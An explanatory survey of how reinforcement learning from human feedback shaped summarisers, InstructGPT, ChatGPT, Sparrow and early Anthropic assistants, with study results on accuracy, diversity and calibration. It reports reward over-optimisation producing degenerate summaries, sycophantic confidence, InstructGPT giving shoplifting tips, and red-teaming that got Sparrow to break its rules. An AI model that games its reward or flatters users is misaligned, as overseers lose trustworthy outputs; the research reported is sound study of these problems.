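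A randomly chosen post shows a clearer gain in accuracy. A woman with two jobs forgot to give one employer her schedule from the other, so the first gave her no shifts that week. The supervised model wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week, and a rater gave its summary 5 for accuracy. The feedback model's summary described the events correctly and scored 7.

Raters sometimes preferred a less accurate summary, though. In one case that the researchers picked to illustrate the trade-off, a bride-to-be was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother, who had left when she was 14. One summary included doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not expressed. The other was fully accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one.

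### From Reddit to news

The researchers next gave the models articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The Reddit models had not been fine-tuned on any news, so a feedback model that had learned only Reddit's conventions should have done badly.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall quality, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 127 | 4.41 |
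| Feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion parameters | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion parameters | 300 | 5.40 |
| Highlights from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model fine-tuned on news, 11 billion parameters | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The Reddit feedback model performed almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries had little more than half as many characters. This is good evidence that it had learned something general about summarising.

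The first three sentences scored highest, which looks like a return of the 2019 problem, so the researchers read a sample of the judgements. In 20 of 143 comparisons, raters had preferred the opening sentences to the published highlights by at least 3 points. Of those 20 highlights, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The sites had apparently written them for readers who had already seen the headline. The raters had good reason for their preference, and a model trained to imitate such highlights learns to add facts that are not in the text.

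### Too much optimisation

The reward model behind these results usually scored better summaries higher. When a person made a small edit to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher in 97% of cases. But when an improvement made a summary shorter, the model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

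Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers against an earlier reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, to see how far training could go before such weaknesses spoiled the summaries. Raters then compared the summarisers' output with the human-written summaries.

Light optimisation improved the summaries, according to raters. As more optimisation moved the model away from its starting point, the summaries got worse, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually, higher rewards went with summaries that people liked less.

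The distance is the average of the logarithm in the KL penalty. Halving the penalty's coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the distance from 3.8 to 19.0. The final 6.7-billion-parameter summariser had a distance of 14. If that is spread evenly over a 48-token summary, each token is about 1.3 times as probable as it was under the supervised model. The most extreme model had a distance of about 250, which makes each token roughly 180 times as probable.

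The over-optimised model's summaries had a strange, uniform style. Its summary of a post about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with swearing and a misspelt plea for help. Summaries of posts about a roommate, a girlfriend and a password left saved on a work computer used many of the same phrases. A reader could still work out roughly what each post was about.

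The pleas for help may come from a flaw in the reward model. Most posts in the data ask for advice, so the researchers tested posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people usually don't. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher only 34% of the time, while the larger reward model did so 75% of the time.

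Over-optimisation also happens with metrics that don't use human feedback. For years researchers had scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. The OpenAI team generated up to 2,048 summaries for a post, picked the one with the highest score, and asked people to judge it. When the team used ROUGE to pick the summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when it used the reward models.

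### A later test finds less factual consistency

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), at the University of Bristol, wanted to make summaries more factual. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, one of their baselines was RLHF on general preferences, which they tested on the same collection of Reddit posts with three models: BART, an older summariser with 406 million parameters; GPT-J, with 6 billion; and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion. For GPT-J they used a model that others had already trained with RLHF. They trained the other two themselves on a public set of human preferences between summaries.

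Their main measure was AlignScore. It divides the post and the summary into chunks, and a neural network estimates how well the best-matching part of the post supports each part of the summary. FactCC uses a second network to estimate whether the post as a whole supports the summary. BARTScore measures how probable the summary is, given the post, according to another language model. Scores closer to zero are better. The table gives each score before and after training on human preferences.

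| Model | AlignScore | FactCC | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 to 73.1 | 43.2 to 41.5 | −3.48 to −3.95 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 to 81.5 | 30.9 to 34.1 | −3.69 to −3.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 to 90.2 | 73.7 to 64.1 | −3.81 to −3.78 |

AlignScore fell for all three models, by 11.8, 8.1 and 1.2 points. The other columns are less consistent, and only BART got worse on every measure. GPT-J did worse on AlignScore but better on FactCC, although both measure factual consistency. Llama's AlignScore barely moved, while its FactCC score dropped by almost 10 points.

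Ye and colleagues also trained versions of the same models specifically for factual consistency, and asked a version of ChatGPT to compare the two kinds of summary. Although the factuality-tuned summaries scored higher on all three measures, ChatGPT chose the ones trained on human preferences in 57% to 61% of cases. Its stated reasons were mostly about detail. The factuality-tuned summaries were more abstract and left out particulars that might have been wrong.

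### Why the two results differ

The two studies measured different things. In 2020, people read the post and scored the summary against it, while the later study used an automatic measure, AlignScore, instead of human scoring. Ye and colleagues themselves point out that even the best automatic measures handle subtle inconsistencies poorly and can give accurate summaries low scores. A model that learns to write fuller summaries in its own words might therefore score lower on AlignScore without making more mistakes.

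The scores also depend heavily on the method used to pick each word. Before any feedback training, BART scored 84.9 on AlignScore with beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once, and 42.5 with random sampling. Much of that gap probably reflects real errors caused by random sampling, but it is far larger than any drop in the table. The Bristol team used beam search for its final tests, whereas the OpenAI team took the most probable token at each step.

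BART is much smaller than either of OpenAI's feedback models, and nobody supervised its training as closely as OpenAI supervised its raters. Llama 3.2 had already had RLHF before its release, so its small drop reflects further training on human preferences, with no version without RLHF for comparison. Comparing three models with such different histories cannot show whether the problem shrinks as models improve.

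One weakness of the 2020 accuracy ratings is that the people who judged the final summaries came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that a model has learned to please its raters, not that the raters are right. If the raters tended to overlook a certain kind of error, training would not discourage it and the accuracy scores would not reveal it. The researchers agreed with 73% of the raters' overall choices in the main evaluation, but agreement on which summary is better is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

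Raters probably overlook errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected outputs from several language models on three tasks, one of which was summarising news. One group of crowdworkers marked each output for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less.

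In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made the models sound either cautious or authoritative, then carefully checked a sample of the outputs for errors. Crowdworkers had missed some of the factual errors and misrepresentations, and they missed more when the text sounded authoritative. In the cautious outputs, they reported more factual errors than usual, while the researchers found fewer than usual. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

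These results suggest that raters may prefer an inaccurate output either because they do not notice the error or because they notice it but care more about something else, as some of those judging the dress-shopping summaries may have done. In both cases, the reward model learns from a preference for the inaccurate output.

OpenAI's raters had more training than the crowdworkers and compared short summaries with short posts, which makes errors easier to catch. The reward model's 97% success with swapped roles also shows that the raters' choices contained a lot of information about accuracy. For the 2020 summariser, the human ratings are therefore better evidence than AlignScore results from other models, and they suggest that its accuracy really did improve. The Bristol results are a reason not to expect the same gain from every summariser trained on general preferences.

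### Preference pairs built around errors

If general preferences give too little weight to accuracy, one remedy is to train on pairs of summaries that differ mainly in accuracy. Ye and colleagues had each model write two similar summaries of the same text, such as the top two results of a beam search. They then scored both summaries with two lightweight automatic measures. One compares the meaning of sentences in the summary and the source, and the other estimates whether the source supports the summary. They kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both measures, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, and trained on the rest with DPO.

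On Reddit posts, AlignScore rose from 84.9 to 94.2 for BART, from 89.6 to 93.8 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 93.5 for Llama. The gain is more convincing because AlignScore was not one of the two measures used to label the pairs. But it is still only one automatic measure, and it works in a similar way to those two.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to turn hospital notes into plain-language summaries for patients. A detector marked medical claims that the notes did not support, and the model revised its summary to fix them. The model was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to prefer the revised summaries over the originals. After this training, it could write better summaries at the first attempt, without the detector.

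Two clinicians, who did not know which system had written each summary, marked the hallucinations (unsupported or contradicted claims) and resolved their disagreements. They found 29 in the original model's summaries, 15 after preference training, and 22 in the detector-guided revisions. Revisions the model made without a detector had 31, so revising helped only when a detector pointed out the errors.

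Supervised fine-tuning on clinician-written instructions nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, to 57. The likely cause is the same problem that affected the news highlights. Clinicians writing to a patient can draw on more than the notes the model receives, so a model trained to imitate their instructions learns to add details that aren't in its notes.

The preference training reduced unsupported claims about medical conditions from 8 to 3, but claims that contradicted the notes stayed at 8. In a discharge summary, a contradiction can be more dangerous than an unsupported claim. The counts are small enough that a few difficult patients could change them noticeably. The same method halved the number of hallucinations in a smaller Llama model, from 26 to 13, but only reduced it from 15 to 13 in a model from Google's Gemma family. A single clinician counted the hallucinations for those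 two models.

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, made their pairs by damaging reference summaries. They replaced names and other specifics with false ones, paraphrased some sentences to introduce unsupported information, and used the damaged version as the rejected half of the pair. They trained four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4o then broke each summary into separate statements and checked them against the source.

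In the model with 0.5 billion parameters, training on the pairs raised the share of supported statements from 0.72 to 0.77, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 0.73. In the model with 1.5 billion, the share rose from 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.84 for supervised fine-tuning. The two methods tied at 0.93 with 3 billion parameters and at 0.96 with 7 billion. These larger models already made few errors, so training on the pairs had less to correct.

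In both studies that varied the pairs, subtle differences worked better than obvious ones. For the smallest Qwen model, replacing names and lightly paraphrasing gave 0.77, but replacing names and rewriting at least half the summary gave 0.71, slightly below the untrained model. Lakara and colleagues think that a heavily damaged summary teaches the model to recognise a difference in style. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with BART on news articles. Training on pairs of nearly identical summaries raised AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6, while pairs with little wording in common raised it only to 72.0.

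The loss of style and detail varied. In the Bristol study, the ChatGPT judge preferred both the summaries trained on human preferences and the ordinary supervised ones to the factuality-tuned ones, though on Reddit posts its preference for the supervised summaries was smaller. The clinicians saw no such loss compared with the original Llama model. Fluency was unchanged at 4.05 out of 5, and coherence rose from 3.83 to 4.28. The detector-guided revisions scored higher, at 4.53 for fluency and 4.48 for coherence, but contained more errors. For the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, DPO gave slightly lower scores than supervised fine-tuning for completeness, relevance and coherence, with no gain in accuracy.

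Some trade-off between completeness and accuracy is unavoidable, because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Lakara and colleagues found that longer summaries tended to be less faithful, and judged their models on the average of faithfulness and completeness. A developer who uses a model as the judge can set the balance between the two explicitly, whereas with human raters it stays implicit in thousands of choices. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, trained a summariser for conversations partly on a model-judged score that gave 40% of the weight to covering key information and 20% to faithfulness. If two summaries are otherwise equal, one with full marks for coverage and half marks for faithfulness gets 50 points from these two criteria, while one with the reverse gets 40.

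## From text predictor to assistant: InstructGPT and ChatGPT

The raters for OpenAI's summariser judged only summaries. By 2022 the company had used the same method to train GPT-3, its large base model from 2020, to follow almost any kind of instruction. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, could already translate, answer questions and write stories. But it treated an instruction as text to continue, and because instructions on the web often follow one another, it could respond with another instruction.

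*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows answers from before and after training to a prompt asking, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing prompts, one of them about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT, the same model after training, wrote the story, in which the frog jumps into a time machine and crosses the Roman Forum before reaching Greece.

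The researchers chose this prompt to make their point, though they did not hand-pick the answers. More than 96% of the training data was in English, so the model had learned something general about following instructions. But when the researchers made the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote most of the story in English and kept the Swedish word for frog.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

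OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. On the flagging and ranking, the company looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

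OpenAI's instructions to raters asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Raters put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT's answer to a question about how to steal from a grocery store reflects the training priority. It gave shoplifting tips, whereas GPT-3 listed other questions, such as how to get away with murder.

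| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Raters 11,295; customers 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Raters 6,623; customers 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 31,144 | Customers | Nothing |

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI warned users that it could train on what they typed. Raters wrote most of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions.

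Ranking several answers at once saved time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI dropped the ties. Each answer appears in several pairs, and a reward model trained on the pairs in shuffled order overfitted after a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses.

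OpenAI used one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, for every size of InstructGPT, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose judgements they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6%. The raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve.

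For reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a term to the objective it had used for the summariser:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the summariser's full reward, including the KL penalty. The new term raises the objective when the model gives a high probability to $z$, ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. For every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, it also trained on eight pieces of this text. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

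### What improved and what got worse

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. To help GPT-3, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before a request so that the model would answer it. The preference for InstructGPT fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given the best of these texts. Raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, although they came from the same two vendors.

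In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only text the user supplied, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, people judged its answers both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's.

InstructGPT's toxicity depended on the prompt. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be biased and offensive, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Two tests of social bias showed no improvement.

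The training also lowered scores on standard benchmarks, an effect OpenAI called an "alignment tax". The table shows the largest models' scores when the prompt included worked examples. The PPO column is for the model trained without the added pretraining text, and the last column is for the finished InstructGPT.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
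| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

When prompts included worked examples, adding pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance. Without examples it recovered less, and the DROP score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2 for InstructGPT. The supervised model had already fallen to 15.8, so most of that loss came before the feedback training. Strengthening the KL penalty could not replace the pretraining text. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength failed to restore the scores, and it lowered the reward.

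Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the raters' instructions. OpenAI had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT wrote that there was no way to predict the result accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's density, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break.

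### What ChatGPT added

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, with the same methods as InstructGPT, but on conversations. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue. For the reward model, it picked chatbot messages at random from conversations with trainers, generated alternatives and had trainers rank them.

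The other addition was a free chat page. Users could reply to a poor answer instead of rewriting the whole prompt, which made the model's mistakes much easier to tolerate. ChatGPT could also challenge a false premise in a prompt. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT wrote that he had died in 1506, then described a hypothetical visit. ChatGPT also started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series, so dialogue data may not explain the whole difference.

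At launch, OpenAI said that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly. And the best answer to imitate depends on the information the model has, which can differ from what the person writing the answer knows. The same problem made clinicians' instructions bad examples for summarising hospital notes. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT could change its answer when a user rephrased the question, and that it was often wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers.

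It also tended to guess what an ambiguous request meant when it should have asked, even though the raters' instructions for the final InstructGPT evaluation listed asking for clarification as a helpful response to a confusing request. OpenAI's data collection probably discouraged such questions. InstructGPT's raters were told to do their best to infer what a user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which removed many of the cases where a question would have been the best reply. Raters also ranked single messages, so a lucky guess looked like a complete answer, while the benefit of a question would only have appeared later in the conversation. ChatGPT did ask sometimes. In one of the launch post's samples, it requested more information about a piece of faulty code.

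### Did feedback make the models helpful?

Supervised fine-tuning helped turn GPT-3 into an assistant, although people often credit RLHF. In OpenAI's tests, raters preferred the supervised model to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given a specially chosen prompt. They preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time, which is the best measure of what RLHF added.

Even that comparison is confounded, because the feedback stages also used different prompts. Raters wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, while customers wrote 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning and testing. Some of InstructGPT's lead may therefore come from training on prompts similar to those in the test.

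Results on TruthfulQA support feedback training more clearly. According to an automatic judge, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but the share that were both true and informative only rose from 25% to 27%. The supervised model seems to have avoided falsehoods largely by giving uninformative answers. InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative 69% of the time.

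Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the strongest challenge in *LIMA*. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a few good examples should be enough for that later training. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning.

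Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA equal to or better than DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with RLHF training, in 65% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. The researchers also checked 50 of LIMA's answers. They found that 44 met the prompt's requirements, and rated 25 of the 50 excellent.

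These percentages include ties, and the models compared with LIMA had been pretrained differently, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of feedback. Human judgement also shaped LIMA's examples. For the 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the researchers took top answers that had scored at least 10 in users' votes. LIMA shows that a model can do without a reward model if people have already selected very good answers for it to imitate.

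OpenAI had found something similar on a larger scale when it fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. The resulting model did slightly worse than the model trained on 13,000 prompts with raters' answers. Collections like FLAN consist mainly of tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

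*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested the claim about abilities by comparing a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific models were far more accurate, so training after pretraining can improve more than style. On the mathematics problems, however, the LIMA-style model won more preference votes, even though many of its answers were wrong. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because LIMA's main evidence and much of the evidence for RLHF consist of such votes.

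A fairer test starts both methods from the same base model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and used GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on summaries and on instructions, for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Its advantage was largest on prompts that asked for several steps in sequence, which were the least like the training data. The supervised model had learned to follow instructions by imitating DaVinci003, so this baseline also benefited indirectly from earlier human feedback.

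Developers still put a lot of work into supervised examples. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses 9 million of them and credits them with bringing out much of the model's capability. RLHF comes last and is used for open-ended qualities that no program can check. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared three sets of supervised examples and found that the best set still produced the best model after DPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes preference tuning as a source of "taste" and notes that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work.

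Supervised examples can turn a text predictor into an assistant without a reward model. Most people judge the assistant's answers to be noticeably better after training on human feedback, which seems to help most with unfamiliar requests.

### Less variety

Early users complained that ChatGPT kept telling the same few jokes, an observation that *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* calls "infamous". Kirk and colleagues measured this lack of variety using the Reddit posts and human comparisons from OpenAI's summariser. They generated 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and calculated how much the summaries of each post differed.

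The RLHF model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but the effect was smaller. Strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its more varied starting point, reduced variety further and made the summaries worse. Early tests on instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety, but the researchers suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, did not suit the longer answers.

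Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, so they could not see how much variety the supervised stage had already removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses the base model as the point of comparison. It studies Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows changes in variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, as percentages of the base model's variety.

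| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before any preference training. Think's supervised examples all came from two other models, which probably explains why its answers became so uniform. Instruct had examples from more sources and kept more variety at that stage, then lost more of it in DPO. Reinforcement learning here used automatic checks, and some of Instruct's preference pairs came from a GPT model's judgements, so these figures don't directly measure the effect of human feedback. But they show that RLHF isn't the only cause of repetitive answers, or always the main one.

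A loss of variety can be an improvement if the missing answers were wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. Only 38% of the loss remained on a test of short programs, compared with 83% on a test of precise formatting instructions. For stories, the base model produced about 7 distinct outputs out of 16, and the finished models produced fewer than 3, but a model used as a judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time.

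Changing the algorithm makes little difference. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. It was 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning and fell to 2.17 with DPO and 2.19 with PPO. Repeated rounds of DPO avoided part of the drop.

Researchers have had more success by rewarding variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this raised variety by 17% in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 6% in one with 7 billion. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) looks for the most varied model that still meets a quality requirement. Its main method beat RLHF on both variety and quality in every setting tested. This suggests that much of the trade-off Kirk and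 colleagues found comes from the training method and is avoidable.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse, even when they improve accuracy.

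*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the effects of the training stages by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the supervised version were both better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is because the stages reward different things. Suppose that for a certain type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. If a right answer instead earns a reward of 1, A earns 0.7 on average and B 0.3, so a model that only maximises reward should always choose A. A KL penalty softens this only slightly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best balance between reward and penalty still raises the probability of A from 70% to 99%.

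Always choosing A is sensible, but the model's 99% no longer reflects how likely A is to be right. This can happen with any reward, whether or not it comes from people. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same contrast in a small Qwen3 model, which was well calibrated after supervised training but overconfident after training on rewards.

Human preferences can add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. This fits the earlier finding that crowdworkers miss more errors in text that sounds authoritative. RLHF can also lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user, a form of sycophancy.

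The effect varies greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared models' accuracy on exam questions where they gave their chosen answer a probability of about 96%. GPT-4, which was trained with RLHF, answered 93% of these questions correctly, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5.

Several methods at least partly restore calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) adds a round of fine-tuning aimed at calibration. Of the four methods it compared, this gave the smallest calibration errors and plain DPO gave the largest. *Know When You're Wrong* recommends supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) keeps the assistant's answers but uses the base model's confidence to correct the assistant's. This method needs no questions with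 known answers, but it needs access to the base model, which companies such as OpenAI rarely release.

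## Sparrow and Claude: helpfulness against harmlessness

InstructGPT gave shoplifting tips because its raters had put helpfulness first. Putting harmlessness first risks making a chatbot unhelpful, since it can avoid nearly all harm by refusing to answer. In 2022 DeepMind and Anthropic each collected separate judgements of the two qualities and measured how much improving one worsened the other. Later that year Anthropic replaced people's judgements of harmlessness with those of a model guided by written principles. It still uses written principles to train its chatbot, Claude, but the document is now much longer.

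### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind built Sparrow for research and did not release it as a product. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues based Sparrow on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model, and wrote 23 rules for Sparrow to follow (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Some rules ban threats and generalisations about groups of people. Others forbid Sparrow to claim to have feelings or offer financial advice.

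Raters read unfinished conversations and chose the best of several replies. In a separate task, they received a single rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and marked whether they had succeeded. Their choices between replies trained an ordinary reward model, and the hostile conversations trained a separate rule model. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule, so one network can handle all 23 rules.

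Raters agree more about specific rules than about harm in general. When two people marked the same conversation, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had said anything harmful, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Specific rules also direct raters to problems they would otherwise overlook. People who were looking for harm in general seldom tried to get financial advice from the chatbot, even though their instructions listed it. But they found at least 19 conversations with harms that no specific rule covered.

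To answer a question, the best version of Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies and picked the one with the highest combined score:

$$\sigma(r - \bar{r}) \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $r$ is the reply's score from the preference model, $\bar{r}$ is the average score, and $q_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply keeps rule $i$. A reply that scores 1 point above average and is certain to keep every rule gets a combined score of 0.73. If it has a 90% chance of breaking one of 23 rules, its combined score only falls to 0.66, because the formula averages over all the rules. That is still higher than the 0.50 for an average reply that breaks none.

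Four of the eight candidate replies used no outside evidence. For the other four, Sparrow wrote two search queries, sent them to Google and based each one on a short extract from one of the results. Raters saw the extract beside the reply, so they could check a claim without doing their own research.

On questions that called for facts, Sparrow gave evidence 84% of the time, and raters judged 78% of those replies plausible and supported by that evidence. The figure was 61% for a version of Chinchilla that always searched and was guided only by a prompt. A supported reply can still be false, because the web page it cites may be wrong. The researchers therefore checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves and found that about 80% of Sparrow's answers were true or mostly true.

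Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training made it more resistant on most rules, but not on those about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. To protect raters' wellbeing, DeepMind had collected less data on these rules. Search was also a problem, because Sparrow could often find a page that supported medical advice or a stereotype.

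Glaese and colleagues also trained versions without some of these parts. When they trained only on preferences, people liked the replies much more but could also get the model to break more rules. Adding the rule model's scores and hostile conversations reduced the violations, and people still clearly preferred the replies to the prompted model's.

Training also made Sparrow less willing to answer "I don't know", which matters on the BBQ test because some of its questions about people from different social groups can't be answered from the text. Sparrow's bias score on those questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is an even balance and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. A rule model that checks one conversation at a time can miss a bias that only shows up across many.

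### Anthropic's first assistant

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with 52-billion-parameter models and choose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful of the two.

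Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons, well below the agreement rates for OpenAI's summariser. Workers also did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work.

| Models that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
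| A model trained to act as if it had a prompt with examples of good conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model picking the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
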